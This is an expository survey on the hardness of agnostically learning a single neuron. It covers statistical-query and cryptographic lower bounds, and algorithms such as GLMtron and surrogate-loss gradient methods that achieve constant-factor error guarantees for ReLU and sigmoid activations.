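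The average of n independent bounded values typically differs from its mean by about 1/√n, so simulating one query of tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² samples, as *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* notes. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 10,000 samples. Lower bounds in this model usually show that an algorithm must either make exponentially many queries, which takes exponential time, or make at least one query with a tiny tolerance, which takes many samples to simulate.

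Many standard methods fit the SQ model, including the low-degree algorithm and gradient descent. The gradient of the squared error is 2·E[(σ(w·x) − y)·σ′(w·x)·x], which Goel and colleagues split into an average over x alone and a correlation of y with σ′(w·x)·x. The general simulation result they cite does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after single examples. Gaussian elimination does not fit the model. It learns a noiseless parity from roughly d examples, although SQ algorithms cannot learn parities efficiently. An SQ lower bound is therefore strong evidence of difficulty, but it does not apply to every algorithm.

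If the labels are ±1, general queries are no more powerful than correlational ones, because

q(x, y) = ½·[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½·y·[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first bracket depends on x alone, and the rest is a correlation with y. With real-valued labels, the two models differ. A learner can use a general query to estimate the average of a bounded version of y²·x₁·x₂, or how often y exceeds 3 when x₁ is positive.

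### Why a single query reveals so little

Suppose the labels are y = g_i(x) for one of M possible targets. Each target has mean square at most β, and any two have a correlation E[g_i(x)·g_j(x)] of at most γ in absolute value. Take a query h with mean square at most 1, and suppose its correlation with m of the targets exceeds τ in absolute value. Pick signs s_i = ±1 that make these m correlations positive. Adding them up and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

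mτ < E[h·Σ s_i·g_i] ≤ √(mβ + m²γ),

so m < β/(τ² − γ). At τ² = 2γ, this is m < β/γ.

0 is a valid answer to the query for all other targets. If the oracle always answers 0, each query therefore eliminates fewer than β/γ targets, so the algorithm needs about M·γ/β queries to find the right one.

High-dimensional space supplies an enormous number of such targets. For any constant c below 1/2, there are 2^Ω(d^c) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most of order d^(c − 1/2). Let g be a function on the line with Hermite coefficients c_k and no terms below degree K. For two of these vectors u and v,

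|E[g(u·x)·g(v·x)]| = |Σ c_k²·(u·v)^k| ≤ |u·v|^K·E[g(t)²].

In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have an inner product of about 0.03. If g has mean square 1 and its Hermite expansion starts at degree 10, its copies along the two directions have a correlation of about 10^(−15). A query then needs a tolerance of about 3·10^(−8), which corresponds to around 10^15 samples.

The remaining task is to find a function g that has no low-degree terms but that a neuron can still predict a little.

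### A neuron learner could train a two-layer network

Goel, Gollakota and Klivans gave the first SQ lower bounds for agnostically learning general non-polynomial activations with Gaussian inputs, in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*. Their reduction turns an efficient learner for one neuron into an efficient learner for certain two-layer networks that earlier work had shown to be hard to learn.

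To build a hard network, choose a plane in d-dimensional space and place 2m unit vectors w_1, …, w_2m in it, with an angle of π/m between neighbors. Give the corresponding neurons alternating signs:

g(x) = (1/2m)·Σ (−1)^i·σ(w_i·x).

The labels are ±1, drawn at random so that their mean at x is tanh(g(x)).

Rotating the plane by π/m moves each neuron onto its neighbor, which flips the sign of g and, since tanh is odd, the sign of tanh(g). In polar coordinates, a function with this symmetry contains only angular frequencies that are odd multiples of m. A polynomial of degree below m contains only frequencies below m, so the network has no Hermite terms below degree m. Placing the plane in exponentially many nearly orthogonal positions produces a family of targets that SQ algorithms can learn only with a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)) or with at least 2^(d^c) queries.

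The reduction assumes a learner with a correlation guarantee. Given any labels y on Gaussian inputs, it returns a function f of bounded norm whose correlation E[f(x)·y] is within ε of the best neuron's. The reduction then trains the network by functional gradient descent, which adjusts a whole function instead of a list of weights:

1. Start with f_0 = 0.
2. At step t, replace each label y by y − tanh(f_t(x)).
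3. Run the neuron learner on the new labels to get a function h_t.
4. Set f_(t+1) = (1 − γ_t)·f_t + γ_t·h_t, with γ_t = 2/(t + 2), and return to step 2.

The new labels follow the negative gradient of a convex loss. For a prediction a and a label y, this loss is the integral of tanh(u) − y from u = 0 to a, so its derivative in a is tanh(a) − y. The proof can't use the squared error of tanh(a) because it is not convex in a.

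Steps 2 to 4 are the Frank–Wolfe method. Each step maximizes correlation with the negative gradient over all weighted averages of neurons and their negatives. This objective is linear, so it is largest at a single neuron or its negative, and a learner for one neuron is enough. After T steps, the loss is within 4D²/(T + 2) of its minimum, where D is the largest root-mean-square distance between two functions in the class. If the gap in the loss is ε, the mean squared distance between tanh(f) and tanh(g) is at most 2ε. Substituting y − tanh(f_t(x)) for y turns every query about the new labels into a query about the original ones, so the whole procedure is an SQ algorithm.

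About 4D²/ε calls to the neuron learner would therefore learn the hard network to within √(2ε) in root mean square. This contradicts the network lower bound only if √(2ε) is well below the root-mean-square size of tanh(g), since otherwise predicting zero would do about as well. The size of m in the final bound therefore depends on how much of the network remains after the cancellation.

For the ReLU with even m, the Fourier series of max(0, cos θ) shows that g has a root-mean-square size of about 0.64/m². The paper uses a weaker lower bound of order m^(−6), which allows m to be of order ε^(−1/12). Any SQ learner for the ReLU with the correlation guarantee then needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(ε^(−1/12))) or at least ε·2^(d^c) queries.

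For the sigmoid, m must be odd. If m is even, neurons pointing in opposite directions add up to constants, and the alternating signs cancel those constants. The paper gives a lower bound of exp(−O(√m)) on the size of the sigmoid network and concludes that the exponent of d is of order log²(1/ε). However, the same Fourier calculation gives a smaller size, exp(−Θ(m^(2/3))), because the high-degree Hermite terms of σ contribute little at angular frequency m until their degree approaches m². With this size, the reduction yields an exponent of order only log^(3/2)(1/ε). The exponent log²(1/ε) is still correct, and the explicit function constructed below gives a more direct proof.

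### Hiding the high-degree part of the neuron

Diakonikolas and colleagues dispense with the network and hide a piece of the neuron itself. Their bounds measure error as root mean square, and so does ε in this subsection and the next. Scale σ so that E[σ(t)²] = 1. Let K be the smallest degree at which some polynomial comes within ε of σ. Let s_high be the part of σ's Hermite expansion from degree K upwards, and let a be its root-mean-square size, which is at least ε. The proof for CSQ algorithms has four steps:

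1. Choose a hidden direction v from the nearly orthogonal set, and let y = (2/(εa))·s_high(v·x). These labels have mean square 4/ε² and no terms below degree K.
2. For two directions u and v, the correlation between the two sets of labels is at most (4/ε²)·|u·v|^K. This is d^(−Ω(K)), provided ε is at least a small negative power of d.
3. The neuron σ(v·x) has correlation 2a/ε ≥ 2 with the labels. Its squared error is therefore 4/ε² − 4a/ε + 1, which is at most 4/ε² − 3.
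4. A learner whose root-mean-square error exceeds the best neuron's by at most ε/8 returns a function f with squared error below 4/ε² − 2. Expanding the square gives 2·E[f(x)·y] > E[f(x)²] + 2, so after scaling f to mean square 1, its correlation with y is at least √2.

The function f is therefore a query that separates v from nearly all other directions. By the counting argument, finding f requires either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(K)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries.

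This matches polynomial regression up to constants in the exponent. The triangle inequality shows that the root-mean-square error of the best degree-K polynomial exceeds the neuron's by at most the distance between the two, however large the labels are. The approximation degree therefore determines the complexity for CSQ algorithms, and a better choice of correlations can improve the exponent by at most a constant factor.

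### General queries need a bounded function

The labels in this construction are real numbers, which general queries can exploit. For example, the square of s_high usually has a degree-2 Hermite term, so averages of y²·x_i·x_j could reveal v. To prevent this, Diakonikolas and colleagues use labels that are ±1 before a final rescaling, with mean g(v·x). The mean then determines the label's distribution, but g must stay between −1 and 1. It must also have no Hermite terms below degree K and must correlate with σ.

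They find g by linear programming duality. If p is any polynomial of degree below K, then E[p(t)·g(t)] = 0 and

E[σ(t)·g(t)] = E[(σ(t) − p(t))·g(t)] ≤ E|σ(t) − p(t)|.

The correlation between g and σ therefore cannot exceed the smallest mean absolute error of such a polynomial. Conversely, by duality, if every polynomial of degree below K has a mean absolute error of at least ε, then some allowed g has a correlation of at least ε with σ. The problem has infinitely many variables and constraints, so the proof uses a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem instead of finite-dimensional duality.

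The last step is to multiply the labels by C = 1/E[σ(t)·g(t)]. When σ is scaled so that its mean square is 1, the neuron σ(v·x) has squared error C² − 1, but no predictor can get below C² if the labels are coin flips. A good learner could therefore tell the two cases apart.

Mean absolute error is never larger than root-mean-square error, so the degree in the SQ bound can be smaller than in the CSQ bound. For the ReLU, the degree falls from order ε^(−4/3) to order 1/ε. For the sigmoid, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove only Ω(log(1/ε)). They convert between the two kinds of error with an inequality that can lose a factor exponential in the degree.

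An explicit function does better for smooth activations. Take

B(t) = h_N(√2·t)·e^(−t²/2).

Cramér's inequality for Hermite functions gives |B(t)| ≤ 1. Averaging B(t) times a polynomial over a Gaussian t amounts to integrating h_N(√2·t) times that polynomial against e^(−t²). The result is zero for every polynomial of degree below N. Substituting s = √2·t then gives

E[σ(t)·B(t)] = b_N/√2,

where b_N is the degree-N Hermite coefficient of the stretched activation σ(s/√2). Stretching the sigmoid only moves its nearest singularities from ±iπ to ±i√2·π, so its odd-degree coefficients are still exp(−Θ(√N)). The correlation is therefore of order ε when N is of order log²(1/ε), and general SQ algorithms face the same exponent as CSQ algorithms.

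For erf, the stretched activation is the sign function blurred at ρ² = 1/2, and the same calculation gives N = Θ(log(1/ε)). For the ReLU, b_N decays like N^(−5/4), so B gives only ε^(−4/5), which is weaker than the 1/ε from duality.

The table gives the exponent of d for weight vectors of length 1, up to constant factors.

| Activation | CSQ lower bound | SQ lower bound | Polynomial regression |
|---|---|---|---|
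| ReLU | ε^(−4/3) | 1/ε | ε^(−4/3) |
| Sigmoid | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) by Diakonikolas and colleagues; log²(1/ε) using B | log²(1/ε) |
| erf | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) using B | log(1/ε) |

At ε = d^(−c) for a small constant c, these lower bounds are superpolynomial in d, as are the running times of polynomial regression. Even for erf, the easiest of the three, the bound is d^Ω(log d). Smoothness thus greatly reduces the complexity, but SQ algorithms still cannot achieve the exact guarantee in polynomial time. For the ReLU, there is a gap between 1/ε and ε^(−4/3), and Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether algorithms can exploit it by using general queries.

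### The best neuron explains almost nothing

At ε = 0.1, the labels in the CSQ construction have mean square 400. The neuron along the hidden direction has squared error at most 397 and may explain less than 1% of the label variance. By the triangle inequality, no neuron with mean square 1 has error below (20 − 1)² = 361. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 400, which is at most 1.11 times OPT.

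The zero predictor therefore meets a constant-factor guarantee with C = 1.11 without using any data. As ε shrinks, the required C approaches 1. The lower bounds make only the last small gain in accuracy computationally hard, and they are consistent with a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves C·OPT + ε.

The size of the labels also affects what ε means. When the root mean square error is near 2/ε, an excess of ε/8 adds about 1/2 to the squared error. So with labels of size 2/ε, even a constant excess in squared error is hard to achieve. If the labels have mean square 1 instead, the neuron must shrink too, which only some activations allow.

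Shrinking the weight vector works for the ReLU because it multiplies the output by a constant. Suppose the labels have mean square 1 and correlation η with ReLU(v·x). The weight vector λv gives squared error 1 − 2λη + λ²/2, which is smallest at λ = 2η, where it equals 1 − 2η². To detect the neuron, a learner must achieve excess squared error of order η² or less. When ε measures excess squared error, the CSQ exponent for the ReLU becomes ε^(−2/3) and the SQ exponent becomes ε^(−1/2). Both bounds are still superpolynomial for small ε, but their exponents no longer match the ε^(−4/3) of polynomial regression.

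A sigmoid cannot shrink in this way. With a unit weight vector, its degree-1 term has a squared size of 0.207² ≈ 0.043. If the labels have mean square at most 1 and no terms of degrees 1 to 4, this term adds 0.043 to the neuron's squared error. The terms of degree 5 and above reduce the error by at most 0.02, because their root-mean-square size is below 0.01. A constant prediction therefore has lower squared error than every sigmoid with a unit weight vector, so a learner can meet the guarantee OPT + ε without learning anything about v. Hiding a direction at high degree therefore gives no lower bound on squared error for the sigmoid with labels between −1 and 1.

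This is why the 2020 bound for the sigmoid concerns correlation. Unlike squared error, correlation does not include the neuron's own mean square, so a tiny correlation counts even when the labels are ±1. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans also show how to turn a squared-error learner into a correlation learner, but their conversion rescales neurons freely, so it applies only to ReLUs. The squared-error bounds for the sigmoid in the table avoid the problem by using large labels.

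### Evidence from sparse parities

Lower bounds for all algorithms need an unproven assumption, since nobody has shown unconditionally that problems of this kind lack polynomial-time algorithms. One such assumption is that sparse parities with noise are hard to learn, which implies the d^Ω(log(1/ε)) bound for proper ReLU learners in the previous section. Goel and colleagues calculated that the correlation between the ReLU and the parity in that reduction falls no faster than about 0.48^k, apart from a factor of order 1/k.

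The same example also gives an unconditional result about gradient descent. Parities on different sets of k positions are exactly uncorrelated, and there are (d choose k) such sets. By the counting argument, a CSQ algorithm therefore needs d^Ω(log(1/ε)) queries if its tolerance is no smaller than an inverse polynomial in d and 1/ε. Goel and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot reach the best ReLU in polynomial time, even with Gaussian inputs.

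Their theorem covers only learners that output a ReLU, and it does not cover smooth activations. Changing the labels removes both restrictions. Let the labels be ±C, where the noisy parity gives the sign and C is one over the neuron's correlation with that sign. If the signs are coin flips, no predictor has squared error below C². If the parity is present, a neuron with mean square at most 1 has squared error at most C² − 1. An improper learner can therefore detect the parity too.

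The sigmoid qualifies when k is odd, because the terms of its Hermite series all contribute to the correlation with the same sign and the degree-k term alone is 2^(−O(k)). Under the parity assumption, any algorithm therefore needs time d^Ω(log(1/ε)) to reach a root-mean-square excess of ε for the sigmoid, whatever form its output takes. As in the hidden-direction argument for squared error, the labels must grow as ε shrinks.

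### Evidence from lattice problems

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) prove a stronger bound for the ReLU in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. They start from learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The input is a list of random integer vectors, each paired with a number. The task is to tell whether the numbers are uniformly random or each is its vector's inner product with a secret vector, plus a little noise, modulo an integer q.

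The assumption is that no algorithm succeeds in dimension d in time 2^O(d^β) for any constant β below 1. The main evidence for this is a quantum reduction from approximating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice. The fastest algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren cite for the lattice problem takes time 2^O(d).

Their reduction turns LWE into a learning problem with Gaussian inputs in three steps:

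1. Convert the integer problem to a continuous one. The input x is now Gaussian, and the accompanying number is v·x plus a little noise, modulo a small period T. The secret is the unit vector v, and T is of order 1/√(k·log d), where k is a parameter that controls the difficulty.
2. Replace the number by +1 if it lies in the first half of the period and by −1 otherwise. The labels now follow a rapid square wave along the direction v. In the other case they are coin flips.
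3. Run the ReLU learner and check whether its squared error is noticeably below 1, the best possible error for coin flips.

The third step requires some ReLU to correlate with the wave. Let r(t) be the correlation between the labels and ReLU(v·x − t). Differentiating r twice in t gives the Gaussian density at t multiplied by the wave, up to sign. This second derivative stays nearly constant over half a period, so r(t) must reach order T² somewhere. After the best rescaling, the ReLU at that t has squared error 1 − Ω(T⁴), or 1 − Ω(1/(k·log d)²).

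Under the LWE assumption, no algorithm can separate the wave from coin flips in time d^O(k^β) for any β < 1. Choosing k so that the gap matches ε gives a running time of at least

d^Ω((1/(ε·log² d))^α) for every constant α < 1/2,

provided ε is at most 1/(log d)^(2 + c) for some constant c > 0. The bound stops growing at 2^(d^0.99), because brute-force search takes time exponential in roughly d. The exponent is close to the ε^(−1/2) that SQ algorithms face with labels of size 1. Compared with the log(1/ε) from sparse parities, it is exponentially larger, and the result covers improper learners.

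Unlike the neurons considered so far, these ReLUs have a threshold t, but this difference is not essential. If we shift the wave by a quarter of a period, the ReLU's kink at 0 produces a correlation of order T² without a threshold. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, remove the threshold for the step activation by expanding the square wave in a Fourier series and showing that its first term dominates the correlation.

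The lower bound does not hold for every smooth activation. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren remark that their result extends to every activation that has a bounded Lipschitz constant and is constant to the left of some point. As worded, this is too broad, since it includes constant functions and the smooth function that equals e^(−1/t) for t > 0 and 0 elsewhere. The derivatives of the latter grow slowly enough that polynomial regression succeeds at a degree of order log⁴(1/ε), which would contradict the lower bound. The proof relies on the kink, because a smooth activation nearly averages out a rapid wave.

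The sigmoid is not constant on any half-line, so the remark does not apply to it. A direct calculation shows that its correlation with the wave is exp(−Θ(1/T)), far below the ReLU's T². If k is of order log d, then so is 1/T, and the correlation is an inverse polynomial in d. With labels scaled up by the inverse of this correlation, the same instance shows that the sigmoid requires time d^Ω(log^β d) for every β < 1, at some root-mean-square excess ε that is an inverse polynomial in d. The lattice assumption thus rules out polynomial-time algorithms for the sigmoid too, but only when the labels grow with d, and the exponent in the runtime bound is much smaller than for the ReLU.

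In April 2026, Huang and Juba still described the hardness of LWE as widely believed. A sufficiently fast algorithm for LWE would invalidate the lattice bounds, and one for noisy sparse parities would invalidate the parity bounds. The SQ and CSQ bounds would still hold in either case, because they apply only to restricted algorithms and are proved without a hardness assumption.

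## Constant-factor guarantees from gradient steps on a convex loss

The lower bounds do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with error C·OPT + ε. Such algorithms exist for a known monotone activation, and the best of them do little more than take gradient steps. The squared error is not convex in w, and gradient descent on it can get stuck.

### Local minima of the squared loss

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. The squared error of a sigmoid neuron is not convex, even with one weight and one example. With x = 1 and y = 0, the error σ(w)² rises from 0 toward 1 as w increases, and it is concave for large w.

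A second example can create a second minimum. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has one weight and the examples are (x = 1, y = 0.9) and (x = 10, y = 0). The mean squared error has a global minimum of 0.108 near w = −0.21 and another local minimum of 0.50 near w = 2.2, where the neuron fits the first example exactly but is wrong by 1 on the second. If we place a copy of this pair along each of the d coordinate axes, the loss becomes an average of d one-dimensional functions, one for each weight. Each function has two local minima, so the loss has 2^d, only one of which is global. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in the 1990s that a single neuron can have exponentially many local minima.

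Gaussian inputs rule out such hand-picked examples, but adversarial labels can still create a bad minimum. Let v have length 1, and let the labels be

y = max(0, v·x) + 0.1·max(0, −v·x).

The best ReLU has weight vector v and error OPT = 0.005. The vector −0.1v is also a local minimum. Its neuron matches the label exactly when v·x is negative and outputs 0 when v·x is positive, so its error is 0.5, or 100 times OPT. Changing the vector's length increases the error. Rotating it by a small angle φ increases the error by order φ² on the inputs where the neuron matches the label and reduces it by only order φ³ on the others. Replacing 0.1 with a small enough positive number makes the ratio of this neuron's error to OPT as large as desired.

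### Two early routes around the problem

Goel and colleagues avoided the squared loss by turning regression into classification. They made the labels yes-or-no and learned a halfspace, a function that outputs yes on one side of a hyperplane and no on the other. Constant-factor algorithms for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs already existed. The resulting ReLU has error O(OPT^(2/3)) + ε. The exponent comes from an averaging argument, which goes roughly as follows.

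Suppose that v has length 1 and that each example is relabeled "yes" if y exceeds a threshold s and "no" otherwise. If v·x ≤ 0, the best ReLU outputs 0, so a yes label means a squared error above s². If v·x > 2s, a no label means a squared error of at least s². Together, these two events have probability at most OPT/s². Inputs with v·x between 0 and 2s may also have the wrong label, and their probability is at most 0.8s. Setting s = OPT^(1/3) balances the two terms. The halfspace v·x > 0 then disagrees with the new labels on a fraction of order OPT^(1/3) of the inputs, and the halfspace learner returns a direction within an angle of that order from v. The squared distance between the two ReLUs is of the same order as the squared angle, so it is at most of order OPT^(2/3).

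Accuracy is lost because an adversary in classification can only flip some of the labels, whereas in regression it can change every label by a small amount. Goel and colleagues left the guarantee O(OPT) + ε as an open problem.

Frei and colleagues analyzed plain gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from w = 0. Each step is

w ← w − (η/n)·Σ (σ(w·x_i) − y_i)·σ′(w·x_i)·x_i,

where η is the step size. Their proof tracks the distance from w to the best vector v, which they take to have length at most 1. The inputs have length at most R, and γ is the smallest slope of σ between −2R and 2R. For strictly increasing σ, a number of samples of order 1/ε² suffices, and the constant in their guarantee is

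C = 12·(L/γ)³ + 2.

The slope γ affects how far a gradient step moves w towards v. The useful part of the gradient contributes the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))·(w·x − v·x)·σ′(w·x), which is at least the average of γ·(w·x − v·x)²·σ′(w·x). The noise ξ = y − σ(v·x) contributes the average of ξ·(w·x − v·x)·σ′(w·x), which can have either sign. The inequality ab ≤ a²/(2γ) + γb²/2 bounds the noise contribution by a term in ξ² plus a term in (w·x − v·x)². Half of the useful part cancels the second term. The remaining noise term is of order OPT/γ, so w keeps approaching v until its error is a multiple of OPT.

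For the ReLU, γ = 0 and the cancellation fails, because the neuron can output 0 at both w·x and v·x even when the two are far apart. Frei and colleagues therefore bound the noise by ‖w − v‖ times R·√OPT. This bound leads to the √OPT in their ReLU guarantee and raises the sample count to order 1/ε⁴. They were unsure whether the square root reflected a limitation of gradient descent or only of their proof. Wang and colleagues add that, for Gaussian inputs, the factor in front of √OPT grows polynomially with the dimension.

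The sigmoid has a positive slope everywhere, but the slope falls like e^(−|t|). With R = 1, the smallest relevant slope is 0.105 and C is 164. With R = 5, the smallest relevant slope, at t = 10, is about 0.000045 and C is about 2·10¹². C grows like e^(6R). A Gaussian input in 100 dimensions has length around 10, so C would be near 10²⁵.

The sigmoid is saturated at such arguments. Increasing the argument from 10 to 11 changes the output by only 0.00003, so the label of such an input gives almost no information about w. But the formula for C assumes that every input could be this uninformative. For Gaussian inputs and a w of length 1, w·x exceeds 3 in absolute value only 0.3% of the time. A proof that uses the average slope should therefore give a much better guarantee than one that uses the smallest slope.

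### The surrogate loss and one GLMtron step

In plain gradient descent, the factor σ′(w·x) erases the contribution of inputs on which the ReLU is inactive or the sigmoid is saturated. Dropping this factor leaves the vector E[(σ(w·x) − y)·x]. This is the gradient of a different function, the surrogate loss

S(w) = E[∫₀^(w·x) (σ(t) − y) dt].

If σ is non-decreasing, S is convex. The derivative of the integral with respect to its upper limit is σ(w·x) − y, which never decreases as w·x grows, so the integral is convex in w·x. Averaging over examples preserves convexity. Equivalently, the Hessian of S, E[σ′(w·x)·xxᵀ], is positive semidefinite when σ′ ≥ 0.

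For σ(t) = t, the surrogate is half the squared loss minus a constant. For the sigmoid, the surrogate is log(1 + e^(w·x)) − y·(w·x) − log 2, which is the logistic regression loss up to the constant. On the two sigmoid examples above, the surrogate has a single minimum near w = −0.30, where the mean squared error is 0.114, close to the best possible 0.108.

Kakade, Kanade, Shamir and Kalai published the corresponding algorithm, GLMtron, in 2011. It repeats the step

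w ← w − (η/n)·Σ (σ(w·x_i) − y_i)·x_i.

The table shows one step for a ReLU with η = 1. The current weight vector is w = (0.5, −0.5), and the labels come from v = (1, 1) without noise.

| x | y | w·x | Output | (Output − y)·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | (0, −1) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |

The average of the last column is (0.167, −0.667), so the new weight vector is (0.333, 0.167). The mean squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.39, and the distance to v falls from 1.58 to 1.07. Plain gradient descent with the same step size multiplies each row by σ′(w·x), which is 0 for the second example. Its new weight vector is (0.333, −0.167), with an error of 0.56. The second example is still inactive, so it doesn't affect the next step either.

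### How far adversarial labels move the minimizer

The gradient of the surrogate S at the best vector v is −E[ξx]. If the noise averages to zero at every x, this gradient is zero, so v minimizes S and GLMtron reaches OPT + ε. Adversarial noise can correlate with x, so the minimum of S may lie elsewhere. The gradient at v still has length at most √OPT, because for any unit vector u, u·x has variance 1 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[ξ(u·x)] ≤ √OPT.

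How far the minimum moves depends on how strongly S curves. Suppose that for some μ > 0,

(∇S(w) − ∇S(v))·(w − v) ≥ μ·‖w − v‖².

At the minimizer ŵ, the gradient ∇S(ŵ) is zero, and the left side equals E[ξx]·(ŵ − v), which is at most √OPT·‖ŵ − v‖. It follows that

‖ŵ − v‖ ≤ √OPT/μ.

For a monotone L-Lipschitz activation, (σ(s) − σ(t))² ≤ L·(σ(s) − σ(t))·(s − t). Setting s = ŵ·x and t = v·x and averaging gives

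D(ŵ) ≤ L·(∇S(ŵ) − ∇S(v))·(ŵ − v) ≤ L·√OPT·‖ŵ − v‖ ≤ (L/μ)·OPT,

where D is the squared distance between the two neurons. The triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors then yields

L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + √(L/μ))²·OPT.

This is a version, with explicit constants, of the argument that *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) used to answer the open question and obtain O(OPT) + ε for the ReLU. That paper states the argument in terms of Chow parameters, which for a function f are the averages E[f(x)·x]. The gradient of S is the difference between the Chow parameters of the neuron and those of the labels, so minimizing S means matching the two. The key step in the paper shows that neurons with similar Chow parameters make similar predictions.

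For a ReLU and Gaussian inputs, E[max(0, w·x)·x] = w/2, so the surrogate is ‖w‖²/4 − w·E[yx]. This gives μ = 1/2 and a minimizer of 2·E[yx], whose error is at most 5.8·OPT. In the earlier example with a bad local minimum at −0.1v, the surrogate's only minimum is at 0.9v, where the squared error is 0.01, or twice OPT.

Other activations require calculating the curvature, which is the smallest eigenvalue of E[σ′(w·x)·xxᵀ] over all w of length at most W. The argument also covers a learner that minimizes S within the ball of radius W, because ∇S(ŵ)·(ŵ − v) ≤ 0 at such a minimum. The table gives the resulting bounds on the squared error as multiples of OPT.

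| Activation | W = 1 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Softplus | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Sigmoid | 5.4 | about 230 |
| erf | 10.8 | about 3,000 |

For erf, the ratio L/μ is exactly (1 + 2W²)^(3/2), and for the sigmoid it also grows like W³. The ratio is still large when the weight vector is long, because most inputs then fall on the flat parts of the activation. However, it grows polynomially in W and does not depend on the dimension, whereas Frei and colleagues' constant grows exponentially with the input radius.

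A learner has to estimate the gradient of S from data. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues note that a direct analysis, which requires the estimate to be accurate in every direction, needs roughly d⁴ samples. They show that the estimated gradient only needs a large enough component along the line from the minimizer to the current w. For bounded labels, this reduces the count to about d/ε² samples, with a running time of about d²/ε².

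They also reduce the constant from C to 1 + η for any fixed η > 0, using an improper learner. The vector ŵ from the surrogate is within O(√OPT) of v, so ŵ·x and v·x differ in sign, and hence in whether the ReLU is active, mainly when ŵ·x is close to zero. The algorithm splits the inputs at ŵ·x = ±s, where s is of order √(OPT·log(1/η)). It fits a linear function where ŵ·x > s, predicts 0 where ŵ·x < −s, and fits a polynomial of degree 1/η³ in between.

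For Gaussian inputs, the number of samples is of order (d/η³)^(1/η³)/ε². For η = 1/2 the degree is 8, and at d = 100 the first factor is about 10²³. This is consistent with the lower bounds for the exact guarantee. If OPT ≤ 1, choosing η = ε gives error at most OPT + 2ε, but the exponent of d becomes 1/ε³.

### Returning to the squared loss

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022) returned to the squared loss in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* and proved a guarantee of O(OPT) + ε for both ReLUs and sigmoids. They show that essentially all points where the gradient vanishes are approximately optimal. The local minimum at −0.1v is one of the exceptions, and whether gradient descent reaches it depends on the starting point. If the algorithm starts at w = 0 and sets the ReLU's slope there to 1, as Frei and colleagues do, its first step is along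 E[yx] = 0.45v, away from the bad minimum.

For the ReLU, the sample count is of order d times a power of log(1/ε), whereas the earlier constant-factor learners needed at least order d/ε. For the sigmoid, the count is about d/ε, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Here C is a universal constant, while the constants in the table above grow with W. The algorithm adds a penalty on the length of w to the squared loss to discourage very long weight vectors, for which the sigmoid is flat on most inputs and the gradient nearly vanishes regardless of w's direction.

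### Sharpness and the number of samples

A simple learner for the ReLU uses the formula 2·E[yx] directly, averaging 2y·x over the data. This average has a squared error of order d/n even when OPT = 0, because the labels vary, so it needs about d/ε samples. Taking many smaller steps helps because each step averages (σ(w·x) − y)·x instead of y·x. As w approaches v, the differences σ(w·x) − y shrink, and so does the sampling error. With a fresh batch of N examples, the squared sampling error of the gradient is of order d·(‖w − v‖² + OPT)/N, up to logarithmic factors.

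Wang and colleagues build their 2023 algorithm on this observation. It runs GLMtron steps on fresh batches, and it works for activations that meet four conditions:

- σ never decreases.
- σ is L-Lipschitz.
- σ′(t) ≥ β for all t > 0, for some constant β > 0.
- σ(0) = 0. The learner can always arrange this by subtracting σ(0) from the activation and the labels.

The ReLU satisfies these conditions with β = 1 and softplus with β = 1/2. The sigmoid and erf do not, because their slopes tend to zero.

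The proof rests on a property called sharpness. Let S₀ be the surrogate loss with the noiseless labels σ(v·x) in place of y. It is μ-sharp if

∇S₀(w)·(w − v) ≥ μ·‖w − v‖².

Since ∇S₀(w) = ∇S(w) − ∇S(v), this is the curvature condition from the previous argument. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues used strong convexity, which requires such an inequality for every pair of points. Wang and colleagues use sharpness, which requires it only between w and the single vector v, and they need it only for ‖w‖ ≤ 2‖v‖. This weaker requirement lets them cover many input distributions beyond the Gaussian.

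Sharpness has a short proof for Gaussian inputs. The function σ(t) − β·max(0, t) never decreases, so its contribution to ∇S₀(w)·(w − v) is at least zero. The remaining part is β times the contribution of a ReLU. The ReLU's contribution is (w/2 − v/2)·(w − v) = ‖w − v‖²/2, so sharpness holds with μ = β/2.

To get from sharpness to C·OPT, write r = ‖w − v‖. The noise changes the gradient by a vector of length at most √OPT, so

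∇S(w)·(w − v) ≥ μr² − √OPT·r.

If r ≥ 2√OPT/μ, the right side is at least μr²/2. In the same region, the gradient has length at most L·r + √OPT ≤ (3/2)·L·r, because μ ≤ L. One step with the exact gradient therefore gives

‖w_new − v‖² = r² − 2η·∇S(w)·(w − v) + η²·‖∇S(w)‖² ≤ (1 − ημ + (9/4)·η²L²)·r².

With η = 2μ/(9L²), the factor on the right is 1 − μ²/(9L²). The squared distance shrinks by at least this factor at every step until r falls below 2√OPT/μ. At that point D(w) ≤ L²r² ≤ 4·(L/μ)²·OPT, and the inequality L(w) ≤ 2D(w) + 2·OPT gives

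L(w) ≤ (8·(L/μ)² + 2)·OPT.

OPT is unknown, so the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached this region, but extra steps do little harm. A step from inside the region increases the distance bound by at most a third, and a step from outside moves the point back towards v.

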